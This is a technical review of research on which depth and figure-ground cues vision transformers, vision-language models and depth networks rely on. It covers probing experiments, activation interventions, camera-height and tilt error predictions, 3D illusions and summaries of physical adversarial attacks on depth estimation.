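Training a probe on ordinary images and testing it on altered ones can show which cues its signal depends on. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies this method to 25 vision transformers, using linear probes trained to label each image patch as object or background. The probes were 96 to 98 percent accurate on new photographs, compared with 80 percent for a rule based only on where objects usually appear.

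The next test of the probes used the same photographs with every texture replaced by a random texture or colour. Accuracy ranged from 86 to 99 percent, so for most encoders the signal did not depend much on texture. But a rule that chose a region by its area alone would have scored 94 percent on these images. Another test used random shapes surrounded by background, in sizes and positions that made such rules unreliable. The area rule dropped to 66 percent, while the best encoder, BEiT-3-L, stayed at 99 percent.

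When symmetry was the only cue, however, the original BEiT-3-L probe was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance. A new probe trained directly on these images reached 80 percent. The encoder thus contains information about symmetry, but its signal for separating object from background does not reflect it. These results do not show whether the encoder's later processing uses that signal.

### Correct depth order behind wrong answers

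In their cue-conflict study of 11 vision-language models, Zou and Marttinen also used probes to look for depth information in the models' internal representations when they answered wrongly. The images were rendered scenes, each with two objects in a room, at least a metre apart in depth, and photographs of indoor scenes.

The photographs show why a model might learn to use vertical position and size. Among pairs of objects with a clear difference in vertical position, the lower one was nearer in 76.3 percent of cases. Among pairs with a clear difference in apparent size, the larger one was nearer in 58.1 percent. Vertical position is the more predictive cue, and in eight of the 11 models, conflicts with it reduced accuracy more than conflicts with size did. This does not establish that the difference in predictiveness caused the difference in accuracy, because the two cues may also differ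 in availability.

Conflicts with vertical position reduced LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's accuracy on rendered scenes to 7.4 percent, so this model followed the misleading cue almost every time.

To find out whether such models also contain the right answer, Zou and Marttinen used the tokens for each object. A token is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for one patch of the image or one piece of text. They averaged the tokens covering object A to get cA, did the same for object B, and took the difference:

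d = cA - cB

They then trained a linear probe to predict from d which object was nearer. The training scenes varied size and vertical position independently of depth, so neither cue could give the answer. The probe's weights, converted back to the original scale of the activations and rescaled to length 1, define a direction v. The depth signal for a new pair is

z = v·d

A positive z means A is nearer, and a negative z means B is. For example, if cA = (3, 1), cB = (1, 2) and v = (0.8, 0.6), then d = (2, -1) and z = 1.6 - 0.6 = 1, so A is nearer. Real tokens contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

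For Qwen3-VL-8B, this signal gave the correct order in 99.0 percent of the rendered vertical conflicts, but the model's answers were correct in only 42.8 percent. So in at least 56 percent of the scenes, the object tokens contained the correct order but the model's answer was wrong.

Controls support the idea that the signal comes from the image. On photographs with a vertical conflict, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.6 percent to about 40 percent when the researchers replaced the photograph with a grey or unrelated image. The probe was as accurate on combinations of object categories absent from its training data (84.4 percent) as it was overall (84.5 percent), so it did not rely on learned associations between categories, such as cups usually being nearer than sofas.

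The gap between the signal and the model's answers is much smaller in photographs, where the signal was correct on 82.6 percent of the vertical conflicts and the model's answers on 75.0 percent. Most of the information the model apparently does not use is therefore in artificial scenes with extreme conflicts.

The signal may also rest on another heuristic cue. The rendered scenes kept their lighting, fog, floor and walls, so a probe could order two objects by how much fog covers each. Zou and Marttinen describe the signal as depth information beyond the two cues they controlled, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Rendering the scenes without fog, or with fog that contradicts the true depth, would show how much of the signal depends on fog.

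### Writing the signal back

A correct signal that has no influence on the answer would be of little use to the model. Zou and Marttinen therefore strengthened it and let the model continue processing:

1. At a chosen layer, calculate z for the two objects.
2. If z is positive, add a multiple of v to every token of object A and subtract the same multiple from every token of object B.
3. If z is negative, do the reverse.
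4. Leave the image, the question and the model's weights unchanged.

In the example above, adding 0.5v to A and subtracting 0.5v from B raises z from 1 to 2. This step doesn't use the true depth order, so if the signal is wrong, the change pushes the answer the wrong way. Zou and Marttinen chose the layer and the size of the change using separate images. For photographs, they also trained a new probe on depth orders estimated by Depth Anything 3, a recent depth model.

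The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the change:

| Images | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | InternVL3-38B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, size conflict | 50.2 → 90.8 | 42.0 → 83.6 | 39.0 → 44.8 | 43.2 → 51.8 | 32.6 → 53.4 |
| Rendered, vertical conflict | 42.8 → 71.4 | 7.4 → 47.0 | 24.2 → 32.2 | 34.0 → 37.6 | 46.8 → 57.0 |
| Photos, size conflict | 77.5 → 78.9 | 53.1 → 65.1 | 70.8 → 70.8 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 64.1 → 57.4 |
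| Photos, vertical conflict | 75.0 → 80.6 | 46.5 → 61.8 | 63.2 → 63.2 | 39.6 → 38.2 | 52.8 → 47.2 |
| Photos, cues agree | 89.2 → 87.9 | 86.2 → 85.2 | 87.5 → 87.5 | 85.2 → 78.4 | 86.9 → 78.0 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the improvement depended on both the direction added and the tokens it was added to. Random directions left accuracy on rendered conflicts almost unchanged, and adding v at the last token, where the model prepares its answer, had little effect. Reversing the direction pushed answers the other way. Telling the model to avoid the two cues made it perform slightly worse, and the largest improvement from supplying an estimated depth map was 9 points, on vertical conflicts.

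The intervention shows that later layers can respond to the depth signal, but not how much they normally do. On rendered scenes, the change was large, equal in size to an average token. A better test of normal use would be to remove the direction and check whether accuracy falls on ordinary images. Some indirect evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B's unmodified answers, which already varied with the signal in photographs but hardly did on rendered scenes. The model seems to use its depth signal mainly in familiar images.

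Both Gemma models lost accuracy on photographs, although the 12B model's small loss on vertical conflicts could be chance. An incorrect signal explains only some of the lost accuracy. On pairs where the cues agreed, Gemma-4-12B made most of its new errors when the signal had the order right, so the change must have disturbed something else. InternVL3-38B's signal was also readable, but strengthening it changed few answers.

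Even for Qwen3-VL-8B, the change is a poor general remedy. It raised accuracy by 5.6 points on photographs with vertical conflicts but lowered it by 1.3 points on those where the cues agreed. In a set containing only these two kinds of photograph, overall accuracy would fall if agreements outnumbered conflicts by more than about four to one. On the depth questions in CV-Bench, where conflicts are rare, accuracy fell from 95.7 to 93.5 percent.

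### Between the objects and the answer

Probing results depend heavily on which token is probed. From the last token, Zou and Marttinen could barely predict which object was nearer in rendered scenes, even though the object tokens still contained the depth order. From the same token, they could predict the letter of the correct option with up to 91.3 percent accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B. At the last token, the model seems to represent the choice between A and B more readily than the relation between the objects.

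The type of probe also matters. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) reports that a linear probe could read depth from the first layer of Qwen3-VL's language model with an average error of 0.074, but the error rose to 0.907 by the last layer. A nonlinear probe had an error of 0.074 at the last layer. The information had become harder to extract with a weighted sum, and a linear probe alone would have suggested that the model had lost it.

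Height and distance may also become mixed at the last token. Min and colleagues took pairs of questions that swapped the two objects, such as whether A is above B and whether B is above A, and subtracted the last token's activations for one question from those for the other. Averaging these differences over many images gave a direction for each relation. They then compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

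index = ¼[cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) - cos(above, close) - cos(below, far)]

An index of zero means the model represents height and distance separately. The index was positive for every model in the comparison. NVILA-Lite-2B had an index of 0.54, while RoboRefer, which started from the same model and had far more spatial training, had 0.36. Part of the overlap may come from the test images, since the farther object was usually the higher one. The index also doesn't track behaviour closely. When Molmo was trained on 2 million spatial examples, its index rose from 0.28 to 0.47, yet it answered slightly more counter examples correctly. How consistently a model represented distance was a better guide to its accuracy on counter examples, with correlations of about 0.76 and 0.80 in two benchmarks.

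Investigators cannot probe most commercial models, because the activations are private, but they can change how the information is presented to the model. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash about rendered scenes, half of which were misleading. In one scene, a cube appears 132 pixels wide and the gap between two other objects only 60, because the cube is nearer the camera. The cube is actually 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85, so the cube would fit through. All three models answered that it would not, but all three answered correctly when Dan gave them an overhead map of the same scene.

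Across 600 such questions, the models were 21 to 35 percentage points more accurate when the picture suggested the right answer than when it suggested a wrong one. With the map, the difference was only 4 to 5 points. When given exact ground coordinates and definitions of the relations, the models answered 99 to 100 percent of the questions correctly. So they can reason about the layout once they have it, and most of their errors come from working out the layout from the picture.

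Dan also probed the activations of two smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B. The probe recovered each object's position on the ground about as well as a calculation from exact pixel measurements did. The maps the models drew kept only 25 and 31 percent of the true ratio of depth to width, so they lost much of what the probe could recover. However, the activations might contain little more than accurate image positions, which the probe converts to ground positions, because every object stood on flat ground, where image position largely determines ground position.

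### A geometric relation between two views

Models that receive several images of a scene can use the epipolar constraint, a geometric relation between the images that doesn't depend on what the scene contains. A point in one image fixes a line of sight from the first camera. That line of sight appears in the second camera's image as a line, called the epipolar line, and the matching point must lie on it.

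The algebra takes three steps. Let X1 be the point's position relative to the first camera. Its position relative to the second is X2 = RX1 + t, where R is the rotation between the cameras and t is the shift. The vectors X2, t and RX1 lie in one plane, so

X2 · (t × RX1) = 0

Replacing the positions with pixel coordinates x1 and x2, each written as (column, row, 1), gives

x2ᵀ F x1 = 0, with F = K2^(-T) [t]× R K1^(-1)

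K1 and K2 contain the two cameras' internal settings, such as focal length, and [t]× is the matrix form of the cross product with t. F is called the fundamental matrix. For two identical cameras side by side, facing the same way, the equation reduces to the rule that matching points lie in the same row.

If the cameras are B metres apart and a point shifts by some number of pixels between the images, its distance is Z = fB/shift. With f = 720 px and B = 0.5 m, a point at 20 m shifts 18 px and a point at 40 m shifts 9 px. The formula doesn't require flat ground or a known object size, so it works for the traffic light and the flying bird, where the contact-point formula fails.

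In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025), Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues looked for this relation in DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3. These transformers estimate scene structure and camera positions from a set of images in a single pass, with no explicit matching or geometric calculation. The researchers trained a small nonlinear probe on each layer to predict F, then measured how far matching points lay from the lines implied by the predicted F.

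In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probe's error dropped sharply in the middle layers, around layers 12 to 14, and kept falling after that. In DUSt3R, the error was already low in the early layers of the decoder, the part that combines the two views. A linear probe gave higher errors but the same pattern.

None of the models was trained to predict F. But VGGT learned to predict camera positions and settings, which determine F, so finding F near the end of VGGT is unsurprising. Bratulić and colleagues also examined the attention heads and counted how often a patch in one image gave the most weight to its true match in the other. In VGGT, heads that did this well began to appear around layer 10, just before F became readable. Traditional reconstruction software also finds matching points first and then calculates the geometry from them.

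The researchers tested whether the matching heads matter by setting those heads' attention to zero, a method called attention knockout. They measured the effect on the model's output by recalculating F from the camera positions it predicted. Disabling the best matching heads in the middle layers of VGGT and Depth Anything 3 raised the error so much that the reconstruction effectively failed. In VGGT, disabling four heads in one layer was enough to do substantial damage. Disabling heads in random early or late layers had no significant effect. DUSt3R was vulnerable in its early layers, where its matching takes place.

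Disabling a whole head may remove other information too, so Bratulić and colleagues also tried blocking only the link between each patch and its match. The damage was smaller but followed the same trend, and the model could still get some information from neighbouring patches. The middle layers might be fragile in general, so a stricter control would disable middle-layer heads that are poor at matching.

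### Where learned expectations still fill in

Geometry explains only part of what these models do. Bratulić and colleagues covered patches of an object in one of two images, hiding the true matches. On average, about half of VGGT's matching heads still gave the most weight to the place where the hidden match would have been. The error in VGGT's camera geometry rose only slightly, but the error rose clearly for two methods that match visible points and then calculate the fundamental matrix.

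The researchers attribute this to learned expectations that fill in missing content. Geometry could also explain some of it, because visible matches around a small patch narrow down where the hidden point must be. Covering a region whose true shape is unusual, such as the spot where a chair is missing a leg, would distinguish the two explanations. A model relying on expectations would place the matches where a normal chair has its leg.

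VGGT also uses lighting. In scenes with identical symmetrical objects arranged in a circle, it could recover the camera geometry when shadows distinguished the objects, while the other methods could not. When the lighting was symmetrical too, every method failed because the images did not determine the answer. VGGT failed more often when the researchers changed the lighting in only one of the two views, for example by removing the shadows or adding neon colours.

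### Why several views may favour geometry

A cue is principled only if the system using it represents or checks the conditions under which the cue works. The reconstruction models partly meet this definition, because they represent the relation between the cameras and their output depends on the heads that match points. But VGGT also produces matches for points it has no view of, so it does not reliably check that a match exists.

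The evidence for single images is weaker. Depth Anything V2 contains information about the horizon, and Qwen3-VL contains the order of objects in depth, but neither result shows that the model calculates distance geometrically. A direct test would be to find the direction in a depth network's activations that encodes the horizon, shift the activations along it, and compare the new distance estimate with the formula's result. For the car whose tyres are 59.4 px below the horizon, raising the represented horizon by 10 px should change the estimate from 20 m to 1,188/69.4, or about 17.1 m, if the network uses the formula. A network that used a fixed table from rows to metres would still estimate 20 m.

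With several views, the shift between images determines distance directly for every object and camera arrangement, whereas a rule based on an object's vertical position in the image would fail whenever the cameras changed. A network that receives only one view can't measure this shift, so it has to rely on regularities in the scenes it has seen. MonoDepth learned from pairs of images but receives only one image when estimating distance, and it came to depend on vertical position. This suggests that the images available when the model runs matter more than those available in training.

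However, the reconstruction models are also newer, larger, and trained on far more varied data, so this comparison does not isolate the number of views. A better experiment would give Depth Anything 3 one view of a scene in which vertical position is misleading, then add a second view. If the number of views explains the difference, the model's error should fall sharply with the second view.

Even with two views of a scene, a model that isn't given the distance between the cameras still needs learned expectations to estimate distances in metres. It can recover the scene's shape from geometry, but not its size. As with a single photograph, shrinking everything in proportion, including the distance between the cameras, leaves the images unchanged. To set the scale, the model needs the scene to contain something whose usual size it has learned.

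## Predicting errors when the camera or scene changes

Once investigators know which cue a model relies on, they can predict many of its errors before running it on the images that cause them. They write down the rule the model seems to follow, list the conditions the rule needs to be accurate, and calculate what the rule would output if one of those conditions failed. If the model's actual output differs from the prediction, the model is using something besides that rule.

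For a depth network that relies on vertical position, the rule is Z = fY/(y - yh), with the focal length f and camera height Y fixed at their training values. With f = 720 px and Y = 1.65 m, the network in effect divides 1,188 by the number of rows between the contact point and wherever it takes the horizon to be. The rule needs the same lens, the same camera height, the right horizon, a flat road and an object that touches it. Breaking these conditions one at a time gives the following predictions:

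| Change | Estimate for an object at 20 m | Estimate for an object at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tilts down, 4 px of the shift uncorrected | 21.4 m | 60.1 m |
| Camera 0.76 m higher | 13.7 m | 34.2 m |
| Camera 0.70 m lower | 34.7 m | 86.8 m |
| Focal length 25 percent longer | 16.0 m | 40.0 m |
| Contact point 0.5 m above the road plane | 28.7 m | 71.7 m |

### Tilt errors grow with the square of the distance

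Tilting the camera down by 0.8 degrees moves the horizon up by about 10 px in the image. At the slope of 0.60 that van Dijk and de Croon measured, MonoDepth's horizon estimate moves up by only 6 px, which leaves it 4 px too low. The point where a car 20 m away touches the road is 59.4 px below the true horizon but only 55.4 px below the estimated one, so the distance estimate is 1,188/55.4 = 21.4 m. At 50 m the true gap is only 23.8 px, so the same 4 px error is a much larger fraction of it and raises the estimate to 60.1 m.

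If e is the number of uncorrected rows, the estimate is

Z' = 1,188/(1,188/Z - e)

For small e, the error is about eZ²/1,188, so it quadruples when the distance doubles. When e is one row, the error is about 0.34 m at 20 m and 2.1 m at 50 m. When e is 4, the rule fails completely at 297 m, where the contact point reaches the row the network uses as the horizon.

Tilting the camera up by the same amount gives 18.7 m and 42.8 m. The two errors do not cancel, because the overestimate is always larger than the underestimate. A car that pitches equally up and down would, on average, place an object at 50 m about 1.5 m too far away. A car's nose also dips when it brakes, so the overestimate tends to occur when the distance matters most.

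These figures depend on the slope, which is uncertain. In an earlier version of their study, van Dijk and de Croon found a slope of 0.71 when they cropped images to imitate tilt. With that slope, the figures become 21.0 m and 57.0 m. Both slopes describe the road surface in the depth map, and estimates for obstacles may follow the horizon less closely. For a network that did not use the horizon, the figures would be 24.0 m and 86.3 m.

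### Height errors grow in proportion

Raising a level camera leaves the horizon at the same place in the image and moves every contact point further below it. With the camera at 2.41 m instead of 1.65 m, the car at 20 m meets the road 86.8 px below the horizon, and the old rule gives 1,188/86.8 = 13.7 m. At any distance, the estimate is 1.65/2.41, or 68 percent, of the true value. Plotting estimates against true distances would therefore distinguish a wrong height, which gives a straight line, from a wrong tilt, which gives a curve. A longer lens also gives a straight line, but it causes the same error in a rule based on apparent size, which a change in camera height does not affect.

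A change in camera height is also harder to correct than a small tilt. Shifting the whole image by a fixed number of rows corrects a small tilt. Raising the camera by 0.76 m, however, moves a contact point 20 m away by 27.4 px and one 50 m away by 10.9 px, so no single shift restores the original view.

### A detector at unfamiliar heights

In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how camera height affects detectors that draw a 3D box around each vehicle. They used CARLA, a driving simulator that can render the same scene from any height. They trained the detectors on 25,000 images taken from the height of a passenger car, then tested them on 5,000 images of another simulated town, with the camera at heights from 0.70 m below to 0.76 m above the training height.

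Their score, average precision, rewards a detector for finding vehicles without adding false boxes. A box counts as correct if the volume it shares with the true box is at least 70 percent of the volume the two cover together. To see which errors mattered, Kumar and colleagues replaced parts of the predicted boxes of one detector, GUP Net, with true values:

| Detector | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
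|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 |
| With true box sizes | 10.3 | 56.2 | 7.2 |
| With true depth | 34.8 | 70.0 | 39.0 |
| With true position in all three directions | 65.4 | 82.4 | 80.7 |
| GUP Net trained at the test height | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 |

Replacing the predicted depth with the true depth restores far more of the score than replacing the predicted size with the true size, but the score stays more than 30 points below its value at the training height. Some of the remaining gap probably also comes from depth errors, because a detector that finds an object's centre in the image multiplies by depth to get its sideways position. A wrong depth therefore also puts the box too far left or right, and correcting the depth alone doesn't fix that.

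GUP Net's average depth error was +0.53 m with the lower camera and -0.63 m with the higher one. The vertical-position rule predicts the same signs but much larger errors, +14.7 m and -6.3 m at 20 m.

An average error of 0.6 m can still lower the score a lot. Shifting an otherwise perfect box for a 4 m car by d metres along its length leaves an overlap of (4 - d)/(4 + d) with the true box, which falls below 70 percent once d exceeds 0.71 m. A 50 percent threshold allows a shift of up to 1.33 m, and GUP Net's score fell less at that threshold, from 76.5 to 41.7 and 41.0.

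### Why the measured errors are small

The design of GUP Net explains part of the difference. *Geometry Uncertainty Projection Network for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the detector, which estimates an object's real height, applies the apparent-size formula, Z = fH/h, and then adds a learned correction. The formula does not contain the camera's height. However, the detector also receives each object's image coordinates, so vertical position can influence both the correction and the estimate of real height.

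If the detector averaged the two rules and every vehicle stood at 20 m, a weight of 10 percent on vertical position would produce the -0.63 m, but producing the +0.53 m would require a weight of less than 4 percent. No single weight fits both, so the detector probably does something more complicated. A large role for size would at least agree with the pasted-car tests by Lian and colleagues, in which size affected two other detectors more than position did.

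Lu and colleagues point out that misjudging a vehicle's real height by 0.1 m can shift its estimated depth by as much as 4 m. For a car 1.5 m tall, that height error is 6.7 percent, which shifts the estimated depth by 1.3 m at a distance of 20 m and by 4 m at 60 m.

Kumar and colleagues averaged the signed errors, so an error of +5 m and one of -5 m cancel. They counted only boxes that closely matched a vehicle in the image, which leaves out every vehicle the detector missed. A plot of signed error against distance would test the rule better than the average does.

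### Checking the two theorems

Kumar and colleagues offer a theorem for each of two ways to estimate depth. One concerns regressed depth, which a network learns to predict from the image. They assume that the prediction falls in a straight line, by β metres for every row that the object's centre moves down. Raising the camera by ΔH moves the centre down by fΔH/Z rows, so the error is

error = -βfΔH/Z

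The theorem is a reasonable argument for the sign of the error but predicts its size poorly, because the predicted error shrinks with distance. If β is 0.2 m per row, raising the camera by 0.76 m gives a predicted error of -5.5 m at 20 m and -2.2 m at 50 m, compared with -6.3 m and -15.8 m under the contact-point rule. The real relation between row and distance is a curve, so a network that followed a straight line would estimate distance badly even at the camera height it was trained on.

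The other theorem concerns ground depth, which comes from the contact-point formula with the camera's actual height put in. According to the theorem, this estimate is too large when the camera is higher and too small when it is lower. If the contact point was originally g rows below the horizon, the formula at the new height gives

Z' = (Y + ΔH)/(g/f + ΔH/Z)

Kumar and colleagues drop the term ΔH/Z because they consider the height change small compared with the distance. The remaining expression exceeds the true depth by fΔH/g, which is their positive trend. But if the contact point is exact, g/f equals Y/Z, so the full denominator is (Y + ΔH)/Z and the whole expression reduces to the true depth, Z.

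For the car at 20 m, the full expression gives 2.41/(0.0825 + 0.038) = 20 m. Dropping the second term in the denominator gives 2.41/0.0825 = 29.2 m. The dropped term is small compared with 1, but so is the 0.0825 it is added to. Their ratio is ΔH/Y, which is 46 percent here and doesn't depend on the car's distance, so the trend in the theorem comes from the approximation.

The trend in the measurements is real, however. A version of the detector that used only ground depth had average errors of -0.80 m with the lower camera and +0.55 m with the higher one. Misplaced contact points are the likely cause. The detector calculates the contact point from the object's centre, the height of its box in the image and a correction, and it learned to predict all three at one camera height.

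A small misplacement could explain both errors. At 20 m, a contact point 2.3 px too high would produce the +0.55 m error, and one 1.4 px too low would produce the -0.80 m error. The true contact point moves by 27.4 px in the first case and 25.2 px in the second, so a detector whose contact points moved only about 92 to 94 percent as far would make both errors. The simulator records each vehicle's true position, so comparing predicted and true contact points would show whether this is the cause.

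### Averaging two estimates

Because the two kinds of estimate err in opposite directions, Kumar and colleagues had the detector average them. The resulting detector, CHARM3R, has a mean depth error within 0.1 m of zero at both extreme heights. Average precision rose from 9.5 to 19.5 with the lower camera and from 7.2 to 27.3 with the higher one, and stayed about the same at the training height.

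Those scores are far below the 71.0 and 62.3 of detectors trained at the right height. Averaging can cancel a shared bias while leaving large errors on individual vehicles, and both GUP Net and CHARM3R did badly beyond 30 m. Ground depth alone scored 26.6 at the training height, half the ordinary detector's score. The formula is correct, but at 50 m an error of one image row causes a depth error of 2 m.

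Learning the weights for the two estimates during training removed nearly all of the benefit, with scores of 8.3 and 9.5. The learned estimate is more accurate at the training height, so relying on the other does little to reduce training error. Supplying the camera's geometry as an extra input, without changing how the detector calculates depth, hardly helped either.

The evidence from real photographs is limited. Kumar and colleagues trained detectors on images from a car-mounted camera 1.51 m above the ground and tested them on images from a campus robot's camera at 0.75 m. Average precision for cars, by the looser 50 percent standard, was 0.02 for GUP Net and 0.30 for CHARM3R, compared with 28.6 for a detector trained on the robot's images. Both detectors failed almost completely, but the two collections differ in many ways besides camera height.

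### Raised objects, slopes and missing shadows

Changes to the scene can break the same rule while the camera stays put. If an object's lowest visible edge is b metres above the road plane, the rule gives

Z' = Z × Y/(Y - b)

Suppose a lorry is 20 m away and its cargo bed hangs 1 m above the road. If the network used the edge of the bed instead of the wheels to estimate distance, it would place the lorry at 50.8 m. If the bed hung 1.65 m above the road, its edge would be level with the camera and the estimate would be infinite.

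The formula also covers slopes, because a rising road lifts everything on it. If the road climbs by 0.5 m over the next 50 m, a gradient of 1 percent, the formula predicts that a car 50 m away will be estimated at 71.7 m. If the road drops by 0.5 m instead, the predicted estimate is 38.4 m. Both errors are larger than the one in the tilt example, even though the slopes are gentle.

MonoDepth overlooked a refrigerator and a dog until van Dijk and de Croon painted shadows beneath them, so some unfamiliar objects should be missing from its depth map under an overcast sky. The network should also detect obstacles that aren't there, since a plain black triangle pasted onto the road appeared as one. A low sun could also shift distance estimates. If a car 20 m away casts a shadow that stretches 2 m towards the camera, and the network mistakes the shadow's near edge for the bottom of the car, it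 would estimate the distance as 18 m.

### Flat pictures that appear solid

Street artists paint holes and staircases on pavements using perspective and shading, cues that normally indicate depth. A model that relies on these cues without checking whether the surface is flat should predict a hole. To test this, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of pavement drawings, murals and large advertisements. They outlined each illusion by hand, leaving out any real people or objects in front of it, and cropped each photograph in four ways to remove much of the surroundings.

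The researchers had no measured depth for these scenes, so they scored how much the depth map bends inside the outline. The bend is the change from one depth step to the next. For three neighbouring depths of 10, 11 and 12 m, the two steps are equal, so the bend is zero. For 10, 11 and 9 m, the steps are +1 and -2, so the bend is -3. One score adds up the strongest bends, and another measures how much the bending changes between the full view and the crop.

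All the depth models had high bending scores. The largest general version of Depth Anything V2 did worse than its predecessor, scoring 995 compared with 495. As a control, Nguyen and colleagues edited the illusion out of a scene, and the score fell from about 861 to 54. In one street scene, a model predicted a flat road from the full photograph and an obstacle from a crop of it.

A model that outputs metres could score higher than one that outputs inverse distance, even when both are correct. On a flat road seen at an angle, inverse distance changes linearly with the image row y, but distance in metres follows a curve because it is proportional to 1/(y - yh), where yh is the row of the horizon.

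Some of these errors may not come from shortcuts. A tight crop of a good illusion may contain nothing that reveals the flat surface, and then no method could get it right from one image. The full photographs are a fairer test because they often show the edge of the drawing and the pavement around it.

A second view should help, since the dots of paint shift between views like points on a flat surface. On another collection of illusions with measured depth, a conventional stereo network had an average relative error of 4 percent, compared with 14 percent for Depth Anything V2. But VGGT and DUSt3R, which also take several images and whose activations contain the geometric relation between views, had errors of 13 and 25 percent respectively. Some of their error may come from getting the overall scale wrong, but a model may also represent the geometry and still predict the depth that the picture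 seems to show.

Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned Depth Anything V2 to flatten the outlined regions while keeping its original output elsewhere. The bending score dropped to 59, which is unsurprising because the training penalised bending directly. The model's error on the other collection fell to 3 percent, which is better evidence that the fine-tuning worked. On ordinary photographs, the model still correctly judged which of two points was nearer 96.1 percent of the time, about one percentage point less than a version trained without the flattening.

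Fine-tuning the whole encoder gave a low bending score of 28, but accuracy on the nearer-or-farther judgments dropped to 58.5 percent, not far above guessing, so a low score alone would not have shown success. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tested their model on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, where flattening the surface would be the dangerous mistake.

### Deliberate attacks on depth models

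Researchers have also looked for physical changes that mislead depth models on purpose. The effects can be large:

- A printed road marking made obstacles about 12 m away appear to be at about 30 m, averaged over eight models, according to Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Beware of Road Markings* (2024).
- Ordinary objects placed in a street scene raised the average depth error by more than 14 m in experiments by Zheng, Hu and colleagues, in *π-Jack*.
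- Printed textures on model vehicles caused errors of more than 10 m in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024).
- Scratches on a lens made vehicles appear up to 32 percent closer or 36 percent farther away when a bright light caught them, as He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, report.
- Light projected onto objects in a scale model of a room made parts of them vanish from the depth map, even with Depth Anything V2, according to Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*.

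The models varied widely around the average for the road marking. The estimated depth rose by 31 percent for the least affected model and by 449 percent for the most affected, with a median of about 100 percent. The models output relative depth, so the figure of 30 m assumes that their output is proportional to distance.

Most of these studies attribute the weakness to the cues that depth models use. Liu, Wu and colleagues made gradient maps for all eight models and found that an obstacle's estimated depth was sensitive to the road near it. They suggest that the models use the road's constant width as a ruler. But a model that relies on the point where the obstacle meets the road would also be sensitive there, so the maps cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

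The direction of the error is a problem for the contact-point explanation. The marking lay on the road between the camera and the obstacle, so it appeared lower in the image. A model that mistook the marking for the foot of the obstacle would have placed the obstacle nearer, but the models placed it farther away.

A marking designed to mislead one model had almost no effect on the others, even with three techniques meant to help it transfer. If the attack disrupted a cue that all the models share, it should have misled them too. The marking therefore seems to exploit the way one particular network responds to fine patterns. The models may all be sensitive to the road but respond differently to what appears there.

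The ordinary objects are better evidence for a shared cue. They carry no special pattern, and Zheng and colleagues report that arrangements chosen using one model misled other models almost as well. Their explanation is that a model can group an object with a similar-looking one at a different distance and give both the wrong depth. But they chose the positions by searching for large errors, so the result does not show how often such arrangements occur by chance.

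The effect of lens scratches is harder to judge. He and colleagues suggest that the streaks disturb object boundaries and the relation between objects and the ground. For a car at 20 m to be judged 36 percent too far away, the point where it touches the ground would have to appear about 16 px higher in the image. To test this explanation, one could check whether the wrong distance estimates match the image rows where streaks cross a vehicle.

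Under the projected light, Depth Anything V2 still detected the edges of a locker but gave most of its surface the depth of the wall behind it. This is not the failure we would expect from the outline cue, because MonoDepth could fill in a car from little more than its outline. Kusakabe and colleagues also found that a pattern designed in simulation for an older network had much less effect when they projected it in the real scene. Knowing a cue can help predict where a depth model is sensitive, but it has so far been a poor guide to how the model responds to a pattern designed to mislead it.

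## Deciding what to do about a heuristic cue

Once investigators know which cue a model uses and when it fails, they have four options:

| Option | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cue and monitor its conditions | The cue works in a known setting, and sensors can check that setting | The system needs something else to rely on outside that setting |
| Supply the missing condition | The link between cue and answer is known | Accurate measurements of the condition |
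| Change the training data | The cue has no dependable link to the answer, and someone can collect or make counterexamples | Labelling or editing images |
| Change the training objective or the finished model | Counterexamples are rare, or full retraining is too expensive | Labels for the cue, and tuning for each model |

The first two options suit vertical position, which works under known, measurable conditions. They do little for a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them, because no measurement would make water a reliable sign of a waterbird.

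### Keeping the cue within an operating range

An operating range lists the conditions under which a model's error stays acceptable. Suppose an engineer accepts errors of up to 10 percent from the depth network that divides 1,188 by the number of rows between the contact point and the horizon. If only one condition changes, the limits are:

- The camera's height must stay between 1.50 and 1.83 m (it was 1.65 m in training).
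- The network's horizon level may be at most 108/Z rows too low, which is 5.4 rows for a car at 20 m and 2.2 rows at 50 m. If the network corrects for 60 percent of a tilt, as MonoDepth roughly did, the camera may tilt down by about 1.1 degrees in the first case and 0.4 degrees in the second.
- The road under the car may be at most 15 cm above the plane of the road under the camera. At 50 m, that is a gradient of only 0.3 percent.

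Each of these limits uses up the whole 10 percent, and on a real road several conditions change at once. If the camera's actual height is Y', the road under the object is b metres above the plane, and the network's horizon is e rows too low, the estimate is 1,188/(720(Y' - b)/Z - e). Requiring this to be no more than 1.1Z gives the longest acceptable distance:

Zmax = (720(Y' - b) - 1,080)/e

Suppose a heavy load lowers the camera by 3 cm, the road under the car ahead is 5 cm too high, and the horizon is one row off. Then Zmax = (720 × 1.57 - 1,080)/1, or about 50 m. The system should mark anything farther away as unreliable. With the horizon two rows off, the limit drops to 25 m. Errors in the other direction need a separate limit, which uses 1,320 in place of 1,080 and a negative e.

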